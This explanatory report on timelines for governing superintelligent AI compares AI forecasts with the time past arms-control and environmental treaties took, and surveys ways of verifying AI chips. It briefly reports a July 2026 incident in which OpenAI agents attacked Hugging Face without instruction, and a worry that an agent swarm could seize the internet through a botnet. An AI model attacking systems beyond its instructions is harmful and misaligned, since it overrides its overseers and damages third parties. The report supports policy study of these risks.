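# Timelines for workable governance of superintelligent AI

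## What has to be in place, and by when

Superintelligent AI would outperform the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. As of December 2026, nobody has announced such a system. Several companies, mostly in the United States and China, are working towards one, and since 2023 some of them have asked governments to regulate the attempt. Whether governments can do that in time depends on when they could have working rules and when they will need them. Forecasters disagree widely about both dates, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

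### Superintelligence, AGI and automated research

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually a lower standard. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A system could meet that definition by outperforming humans at work such as bookkeeping, customer service and ordinary programming, and still be worse than the best people in many fields.

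A third milestone, the automation of AI research, matters at least as much for timing. AI companies already use their models to speed up work on the next ones, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. If the loop ran with little human involvement, getting from there to superintelligence might take months instead of decades, though nobody has seen this happen. Many forecasters therefore predict a date for automated research and treat superintelligence as a consequence of it.

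### What workable governance consists of

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for AI efforts above some threshold of capability or computing resources. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Its AI counterpart would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments might combine the competing efforts into one project, or everyone might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year.

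They also outlined a sequence in which companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, then individual countries would, and the international authority would come later. They gave no dates and conceded that how to make a superintelligence safe was an open research question. Three and a half years later, no such authority exists.

From here on, workable governance means rules on developing and using superintelligent AI that bind the main developers, that outsiders can check, that somebody enforces, and that are in operation before anyone needs them. A voluntary pledge doesn't bind a company, since the company can withdraw it. A law in one country may also fail to bind the main developers if the strongest competitor is in another. Binding one developer at a time does little because developers are under pressure to compete. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum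 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that American AI leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

Rules also need a standard for approving a system. One candidate is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

Verification is the process by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Most proposals for it start from compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI. Software is easy to copy and hide, whereas a data centre full of chips is large, expensive and uses a lot of electricity. Altman and his co-authors thought in 2023 that tracking compute and energy use could help a lot. In practice, verification could mean counting chips, inspecting the buildings that house them and confirming what the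 chips are doing.

Verification is meant to detect covert projects, meaning AI development that one party hides from the others in breach of the agreement. Inspectors have to catch such a project within the response window, which is the time a country has to act after another begins a secret advance and before that advance becomes decisive. If AI speeds up AI research, the window shrinks, and an inspection method that was fast enough one year may be too slow the next.

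### Why proposals centre on the United States and China

In an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described China as "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and as the country most likely to overtake it. An agreement that lacked either country would leave out some of the developers most able to reach superintelligence.

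The best-known detailed proposal begins with the US and China for the same reason. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a scenario in which the two countries agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence to 2040. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo explains that the deal would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Instead of a global regulator, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what was going on. The group recommends Plan A but gives it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

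It is less settled whether the US and China have to act at the same time. Kokotajlo now thinks that the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress and would slow along with it. Amodei wants any slowdown to come with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so that China can't use the time to overtake the US, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If Kokotajlo is right about this dependence, American law alone could cover most of the danger until Chinese developers can make frontier advances of their own.

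### Four stages that forecasts confuse

"There will be a treaty by 2030" can mean at least four things: governments will have signed a text, the text will have entered into force (usually after enough of them have ratified it), the parties will be able to check one another's compliance, or somebody will be able to stop breaches.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how far apart signature, entry into force, monitoring and enforcement can be. Governments opened the treaty for signature in September 1996. Three decades later it has near-universal support but is still not in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*. A worldwide network of sensors already monitors for tests and detected all six of North Korea's between 2006 and 2017, although the on-site inspections that the treaty provides for can begin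 only after entry into force. Nobody stopped those six tests, and North Korea had never signed the treaty.

According to the Arms Control Association, states that signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty are legally obliged not to test even before it takes effect, and the treaty has created a global norm against testing. So forecasts of "1996" and "not within thirty years" could both have been right, the first about signature and the second about entry into force.

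In September 2026, the heads of the largest American technology companies signed an AI safety accord in connection with a White House lunch. Zvi Mowshowitz described it as "morally binding", in quotation marks, in issue *AI #188* of his AI newsletter. The accord cleared the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The choice of stage also changes the odds that people give for a US–China deal. In October 2025, the page *Forecasting AI Futures* on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, showed a 26% chance that the two countries would sign a treaty before 2030 to control or monitor AI development, and a 16% chance that they would be party to one in 2030. Only 26 people had answered the first question and 22 the second, so the gap is an illustration at best. Neither question covers whether anyone could detect or stop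 a breach.

Some of the stages can overlap. Ratification has to wait until diplomats finish the text, but engineers can design and test inspection equipment during the negotiations, so a forecaster who adds up every stage end to end will get a date that is too late. Workable governance needs all four stages, which makes the date of signature too early an estimate. A sensible starting point for each stage is its base rate, which is how often, or how fast, similar things happened in the past.

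### When the rules would be needed

Forecasts of advanced AI suffer from the same confusion, because each one tracks a different milestone. The AI Futures Project uses two that concern a company's own staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar for a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point where a company forced to choose would keep an all-AI research staff over the world's top human researchers working without AI.

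Metaculus asks separately about "weakly general AI", which has to pass a short list of tests, and a "first general AI system", which must also do physical work such as assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

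| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | End of 2028 |
| Plan A, July 2026 | Superintelligence, if nobody intervenes | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
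| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The dates range from 2027 to 2050, partly because the definitions differ. A company could automate its own research years before any system beat nine in ten professionals in every desk job, so the first and last rows don't directly contradict each other. The Institute's medians also exclude the possibility that AGI comes after 2100 or never, and including it would make them later. Even so, it is hard to believe both that research will be automated in 2027 and that AGI will then take another twenty years, so there is also a real disagreement about how much follows from automated research.

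In October 2025, the median estimate from 332 Metaculus forecasters was that superintelligence would arrive 32.3 months after weak AGI. Adding that to August 2028, a different group's median, gives spring 2031. Medians from different groups can't strictly be added, but the result is close to Plan A's 2030.

The early dates have moved a great deal within a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over the three months to April 2026. In August the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again, and Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November everyone who wrote the update thought that milestone was likely to arrive in 2027.

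Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because of an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR, as quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of a race that ends in catastrophe. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion.

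*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues the opposite, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Forecasters often measure progress by the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Naam finds that at 80% reliability, this length grew far more slowly on OpenAI's real work between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and real research is messier.

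Both findings may be correct, since METR's concerns well-specified tasks at Anthropic and Naam's concerns messy work at two other companies. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released the same detail. Which forecast is right depends on how much of AI research is well specified, and neither source establishes that. In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that it was unclear which task length would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. They came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

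Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, falls between them, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also complains that some people now treat 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. His advice for planners is probably the most usable part of the debate. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it would fail should the crucial events come later.

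Governance has to be in place before superintelligence arrives, because rules that took effect only then would have to restrain a system more capable than the people enforcing them. Plan A would ban runaway self-improvement, which comes earlier, and Amodei wants speed limits at that stage too. On the short forecasts, the rules would have to be in operation in 2027 or 2028. The Metaculus date for the first general AI system would move the deadline to the early 2030s, and the forecast from the Institute's panel would move it to the 2040s.

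Some dangers may also arise before AI research is automated. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being instructed to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. On that timeline, some rules would become necessary between March and September 2027.

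### How slowing development moves the deadline

The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a slowdown would make the date later, so the deadline depends partly on what governance is adopted before then. A modest early measure could give governments time to build a stronger one. Forecasting automated research for 2028 and workable rules for 2032 therefore doesn't show that the rules will be late, because interim limits might delay the research.

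On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories believed the world lacked such tools, both technical and governmental (Fortune, 2026). They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter is rather discouraging evidence on timing, since the people closest to the technology were asking governments in mid-2026 to begin work on tools for controlling its pace.

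By September some of them wanted to slow down. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, Axios reported. In an essay the same month, Amodei called for a slower pace of improvement. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but he argues that today's models are worth studying. Amodei believes that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability, and they used it to work on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

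That sentence is conditional. Amodei doesn't predict that slowing down will gain a year or two, or claim that governments could finish building institutions in that time. He proposes three steps: companies give independent evaluators employee-like access, developers in democratic countries coordinate on standards and pace, and governments seek whatever agreements with authoritarian states they can verify. Altman agreed with the call to pace frontier development. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

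On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for American legislation and repeated that he considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The proposed law could include a 60-to-90-day waiting period before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successors, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and for now it would observe a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

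The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14 days hardly worth commenting on. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days and would delay only Anthropic. Six waits under the proposed law come to 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months, which is at least close to Amodei's extra year. Both totals are upper limits, because a company's staff could keep researching with the previous model during each wait.

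Others want to remove the deadline by banning superintelligent AI permanently. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do this, Common Dreams reports. The United States would still have to deal with foreign developers after an American ban.

Time gained in any of these ways can be lost. Companies would probably keep building data centres during a slowdown, and Kokotajlo warns in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that if an agreement collapsed, developers might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times the compute they had when they stopped. They would then cover the last stretch to superintelligence faster than if nobody had slowed down. Plan A therefore provides for destroying the data centres built after the deal if the deal fails.

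## How long past agreements took

The simplest way to estimate how long governments would need is to look at how long earlier agreements took. Forecasters call a set of comparable cases a reference class. The one used here has eight cases that people have compared with AI governance, and the estimate depends heavily on which cases are included.

Three of the agreements deal with nuclear technology worldwide: the IAEA safeguards (inspections that check whether civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use), the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges most countries never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans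 an entire class of weapons. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the Paris Agreement covers climate change, and the World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement was negotiated in response to COVID-19.

| Agreement | First serious proposal | Adoption | Entry into force | Working verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and its safeguards | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1962 (first inspection) |
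| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 1972 (first safeguards agreement under the treaty) |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 (first inspections) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1972 | September 1992 | April 1997 | June 1997 (first inspections) |
| Montreal Protocol | May 1981 | September 1987 | January 1989 | June 1990 (procedure for handling non-compliance) |
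| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | April 1954 | September 1996 | Not in force | Sensors only, no inspections |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | December 2024 (first reports due under common rules) |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | November 2020 | May 2025, without its annex | Not in force | None |

Most of the later dates are documented. For example, the IAEA's *Statute* took effect on 29 July 1957, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT)* dates the NPT's entry into force to 5 March 1970. The dates in the first column require more judgement, because they mark when a government, a leader or an international body formally proposed something close to the eventual agreement. For the IAEA, that is President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, which the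 IAEA's *History* treats as the agency's origin. For the NPT, it is a resolution that Ireland introduced at the UN in 1958, the first of several that led to the treaty, according to *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs.

Other starting points would be defensible. The INF row begins with President Reagan's offer to cancel American deployments if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles, but NTI's *INF Treaty* begins its account in early 1977, when the Soviet Union started deploying the SS-20 missile. The Paris row begins with the mandate governments agreed in Durban in 2011, which leaves out the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009. Starting with the Bali talks of 2007 would double the time to adoption.

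The last column also combines stronger and weaker forms of checking. Inspectors visit sites under the nuclear and chemical agreements. Under the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, governments report their own figures and others review them, which is much weaker.

### The two unfinished agreements

The test-ban treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that haven't.

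The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but left its most contentious part for an annex. The annex would govern how countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and who gets the resulting vaccines and treatments. Countries must finish it before they can sign and ratify the agreement, according to a May 2026 WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

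WHO member states have already missed one deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). Two more weeks of talks in July produced no consensus, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developed countries want anonymous access to the genetic sequences, and developing countries fear that they would then hand over their data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that negotiators were still discussing in September what to call a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and that a few delegations saw no reason to rush. After another round in November, the target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS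 Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

### Calculating the base rate

The next table shows the intervals between these dates, in years. Where a date gives only the year, the calculation uses the middle of that year. A plus sign marks an interval that was still running in December 2026.

| Agreement | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Entry into force to verification | Whole process |
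|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and its safeguards | 2.9 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 9.9 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 14.0 |
| INF Treaty | 6.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 20.4 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 25.2 |
| Montreal Protocol | 6.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 42.4 | 30.2+ | Not started | 72+ |
| Paris Agreement | 4.0 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 4.5 | 1.5+ | Not started | 6+ |
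| **Median of completed intervals** | **6.2** | **1.1** | **1.9** | **11.1** |

The median is the middle value in an ordered list, or the average of the middle two when the list has an even number of values. All eight agreements reached adoption, after 2.9, 4.0, 4.5, 6.1, 6.3, 9.9, 20.4 and 42.4 years, so the median is 6.2 years. Six have entered into force, and the middle two times for that stage are 0.9 and 1.3 years, which average 1.1. The middle two times are 1.5 and 2.3 years for verification, which average 1.9, and 9.1 and 13.1 years for the whole process, which average 11.1. The three stage medians add up to 9.2 years, less than the median for the whole process, because no single agreement was typical at every stage.

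Agreeing on a text took most of the time, accounting for more than two-thirds of the process in four of the six completed cases. Ratification usually took less than two years, though people often treat it as the main obstacle.

The 11-year median holds up reasonably well when the table's more debatable choices change. Counting only agreements with real inspectors leaves four cases, with a median of 11.3 years. The table's 1972 date for the NPT's verification is generous, since it rests on a safeguards agreement with one small country, Finland, and Japan and the Euratom countries of western Europe ratified the treaty only in the mid-1970s. Moving that date to 1976 adds about four years to the NPT's row but doesn't change the median.

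Applying the figure to AI requires a date for the first serious proposal. Counting from OpenAI's call for an international authority in May 2023, 11.1 years leads to mid-2034. The INF Treaty's 6.6 years leads to around the start of 2030, which is still too late for a deadline of 2027 or 2028. Both dates would be later under the table's rule, which counts from a formal proposal by a government or an international body, because OpenAI is a company.

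### What made some of them fast

The INF negotiations took six years and were stalled for most of that time. The United States had long demanded on-site inspection in arms control, and the Soviet Union accepted it under Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Reagan had maintained from the beginning that having no treaty was better than having one that nobody could effectively verify (Reagan Library, 1988). After the Soviet Union accepted inspection, the two sides signed the treaty within the year.

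After that, the INF Treaty moved quickly. The Senate approved it on 27 May 1988 and it entered into force five days later, according to the US Department of Defense. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) reports that inspections began on 1 July. There were more than 230 in the first year. The Pentagon had set up the agency that ran the American side in January, while the Senate was still considering the treaty, and it started with 40 people.

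Several things helped besides the Soviet leaders' change of mind. Only two governments had to agree. The missiles were large objects that inspectors could count and watch being destroyed, and both countries already had satellites to look for others. Each country could still threaten the other, because it kept thousands of warheads on long-range missiles, submarines and bombers.

The Montreal Protocol had many more parties, but a few companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it covered. The largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986 as work on substitutes progressed. Scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and a thinner ozone layer threatened everyone. The first version of the protocol was also modest. It required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs over about a decade, gave poorer countries ten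 more years, and left a full phase-out for later amendments.

The Paris Agreement was in force within eleven months of being adopted because governments choose their own emissions targets, so ratifying it committed them to little. The first round of reports under its common reporting rules came another eight years later.

### What made others slow

The Chemical Weapons Convention has to cover an ordinary civilian industry, because many of the chemicals that go into weapons also go into pesticides, plastics or ink. Negotiators had to find a way, during the Cold War, to let inspectors into commercial plants without giving away trade secrets. The first inspections began within weeks of the convention's entry into force because a preparatory commission had spent the previous four years writing procedures and training inspectors. Those years are counted in the ratification column, so the gap between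 entry into force and the first inspections understates how long the preparation took.

Most treaties enter into force once a set number of countries have ratified them, but the test-ban treaty needs ratification by 44 specific states, so any one of them can block it. Under the usual rule, it would probably have entered into force long ago, though without several of the countries whose tests it was meant to stop.

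The IAEA's inspectors had no model to copy. Grumm, a former head of safeguards at the agency, recalls in *IAEA safeguards* that in 1959 the division had five professionals, two secretaries, no inspectors and no facilities to inspect. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards*, the first rules came in January 1961 and covered only reactors up to 100 thermal megawatts. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway, and extended the rules to larger reactors in 1964.

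The IAEA was under little pressure to hurry during those five years because it had nothing to inspect. Until the early 1960s, the United States used its own bilateral rights to check the technology it exported, and only then began to transfer those rights to the IAEA. The five years therefore don't show how long it takes to build an inspectorate.

The years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are better evidence of how long the work itself takes. The treaty gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a far larger job, and Grumm calls turning the treaty's terms into numbers a "stumbling block". Officials had to decide how much missing material would count as significant, how soon inspectors should detect the loss and how likely they should be to detect it. Each answer was a compromise between what governments wanted and what inspectors could achieve, and settling them took several years.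 The number of inspectors grew from 40 in 1970 to 190 by the end of 1986.

All of this concerned material that countries had declared. The agency had only weak access to look for undeclared activities until after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had been under safeguards for years. Stronger agreements, called additional protocols, followed. The first entered into force for Australia in 1997, according to the IAEA, 35 years after the first inspection. An AI agreement would need the ability to find covert projects from the start, so the 1962 date in the table understates how long the IAEA took to develop a comparable system.

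### Agreements missing from the list

The table includes only agreements that produced a text, because people rarely compile lists of negotiations that failed to produce one. This is a significant problem because it biases the median time downwards.

Adding three failures to the list would bring it to eleven cases and put the median, the sixth case, somewhere between 14 and 25 years, depending on when countries complete the Pandemic Agreement. The first failure is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to place atomic energy under an international authority, which failed in the United Nations. The second is a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, which governments have called for since 1993 without ever agreeing on a text. The third is an inspectorate for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force without one since 1975. Talks on adding one collapsed in 2001.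 Four more failures, which wouldn't be hard to find, would leave no median because fewer than half of the cases would have finished.

The 11-year median covers only how long governments take when they do reach an agreement, so a forecaster who quotes it alone is in effect assuming that they will certainly reach one. The likelihood of success is better estimated separately. Of the eleven proposals, three (27%) had led to working verification within eleven years, and the Pandemic Agreement could still become a fourth. The 27% deserves little weight, because adding or removing two cases would change it so much.

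Leaving out unfinished treaties causes a related error. The table's median time to entry into force is calculated without the test-ban treaty, which is the slowest case, and the Pandemic Agreement, because neither has an end date. Statisticians call such cases censored, and count each one as taking at least as long as it has taken so far. The Pandemic Agreement will need at least two years from adoption if its annex goes to the Assembly in May 2027. With both treaties included, the middle two of the eight times are 1.3 and 1.7 years, so the median rises from 1.1 to 1.5 years. The median for the whole process is then between 11.1 and about 13.5 years.

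The cases also aren't independent. The NPT could use an existing inspectorate, and the chemical weapons negotiators finished their text after Moscow had accepted foreign inspectors under the INF Treaty. A forecaster can take this as mildly good news, because AI negotiators would have all of these precedents to build on.

### Which class AI belongs to

Optimists about an agreement tend to compare it to the INF Treaty because two countries matter most, frontier AI needs large data centres that are hard to hide, and both governments would have reason to fear losing control of a superintelligence. On that view, the relevant precedent took six or seven years, most of which passed before a leader changed his mind.

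The main objection is that AI is dual-use, meaning the same chips and software have both dangerous and ordinary civilian uses. An SS-20 missile had no civilian value, so destroying it cost the Soviet economy nothing. Companies use AI chips for medical research, advertising, weather forecasts and much else, so any limit on them would have an economic cost that voters and investors would notice. Each government would also give up a possible lead in AI, whereas the INF Treaty left both sides with plenty of other missiles.

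Nuclear power offers a partial answer to this, since reactors and enriched uranium are also dual-use. As Grumm explains, the United States first tried and failed to deny nuclear know-how to other countries. Eisenhower then proposed sharing the technology with countries that accepted checks on how they used it, and governments created the IAEA on the basis of this bargain. An AI agreement might similarly offer access to advanced chips in return for inspection.

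The comparison with nuclear safeguards gets weaker as the number of sites grows. At the end of 1986 the IAEA had 485 nuclear facilities and 414 other locations under safeguards, and its inspectors made 2,050 inspections that year. If an agreement covered only the largest data centres, inspectors might face a task of roughly that size. If it covered every building with enough chips to matter, the task could be far bigger. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb doesn't shrink every year. Software is even harder to control because it is so easy to copy. In that respect AI is more like biology, where the Biological Weapons Convention has gone half a century without inspectors.

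Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a futures research group, argues in *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (2026) that nuclear energy is much simpler to govern than AI. Uranium, he writes, can't rewrite its own atomic code and isn't smarter than the people managing it.

The right comparison depends on what the agreement is supposed to do. A deal between Washington and Beijing about the largest data centres would be most like the INF Treaty and the IAEA, which took 6.6 and 8.6 years. A global treaty on developing and using advanced AI would be closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took 25 years. It could also get held up by a long dispute over who gets the benefits, as the Pandemic Agreement is now. For a deadline in the early 2030s, the narrow deal seems the more useful comparison, because the broad one would almost certainly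 be late.

### The Millennium Project's estimate

The best-known estimate for a broad treaty comes from Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, written around the end of 2022. Glenn estimated that governments might need "ten, twenty, or more years" to negotiate a worldwide treaty on AGI, ratify it and build a system for enforcing it. Since some experts expected AGI within ten to twenty years, he wanted work to begin at once. He also used the estimate to reassure people who fear that regulation will stifle AGI, arguing that developers would have ten or more years before anyone could enforce a rule against them.

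Glenn cites no source for the estimate and shows no calculation. Others have repeated it, including the Finland Futures Research Centre (2023), which wrote in its slides that the treaty might take more than ten or twenty years. The Millennium Project surveyed experts at the end of 2023, and about 230 people from around the world took part. The twelve questions, published in *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), were about which rules and institutions would work, and none asked how long a treaty would take. Only 51% of participants rated even the most popular of five governance models as having high or very high effectiveness, and some doubted that the UN could enforce anything, given its record on nuclear proliferation, landmines and greenhouse gases.

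The estimate is therefore one experienced person's judgement, but a reasonable one for the kind of treaty he has in mind. Ten years is close to the median in the table, and twenty is between the times for the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The estimate is little use for predicting how long a bilateral deal would take, because that wouldn't need a UN agency or a worldwide ratification campaign.

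In January 2026 Glenn himself made the common argument that emergencies shorten timelines. He cited a forecast of AGI within three to five years and called on political leaders to act faster than they ever had before. He argued that shared fear of a nuclear arms race led to agreements to manage it during the Cold War, and that shared fear of an AGI race should do the same. Two months later the Club of Rome, a think tank, was still asking the UN to hold a special session on AGI, according to The Millennium Project's *Open Letter calling for an urgent UN Special Session on AGI* (2026).

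The table partly supports this reply. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol little more than two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, and the United States and the Soviet Union went from a breakthrough in the INF Treaty talks to inspections in under two years. But European Council President Charles Michel proposed a pandemic treaty during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had already killed more than a million people, and six years later no country can sign it. Fear seems to help most when governments already agree on the remedy and have some way to check it, and they still largely lack both for AI.

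## How long it would take to build ways of checking compliance

Inspectors could count AI chips much as they counted missiles under the INF Treaty, but the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions one day and to train a more powerful model the next, and inspectors can't tell which by looking at it. Checking an AI agreement therefore involves four tasks: having countries declare their chips and the chips' locations, sending inspectors to the data centres to confirm the declarations, determining what the chips are computing without learning the owner's secrets, and continuing to search for undeclared sites.

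Declarations and visits could start within a year if governments were determined. Most of the equipment for checking computations exists only as designs and laboratory tests, and searches for hidden sites may never be conclusive.

### Declaring and locating chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that countries could set up a register of AI chips in less than a year. The register would list each chip's owner and location, and owners would update it whenever they sold or moved a chip. Scher and Thiergart wrote the study at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. They assumed that governments everywhere would act with the urgency of the United States after 11 September 2001. They called their assumptions very optimistic and had low confidence in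 most of their numbers.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million of them worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large buildings.

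In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought there were probably a few million high-performance AI chips in the world. Their definition may have been narrower than Epoch's, but the stock has certainly grown since, so there are more existing chips to find and fit with equipment. Governments could start recording sales now, without a treaty, so that inspectors have fewer chips to track down later.

The nearest thing to a trial is in the United Arab Emirates, where the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced in February 2026 that it intended to track its American chips cryptographically and let US officials confirm that nobody was misusing them. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026) reports that an American official, Jacob Helberg, told Congress this was a voluntary pilot for a possible model. G42 needs Washington's permission to buy those chips, which gives it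 a good reason to cooperate that a rival government might not have.

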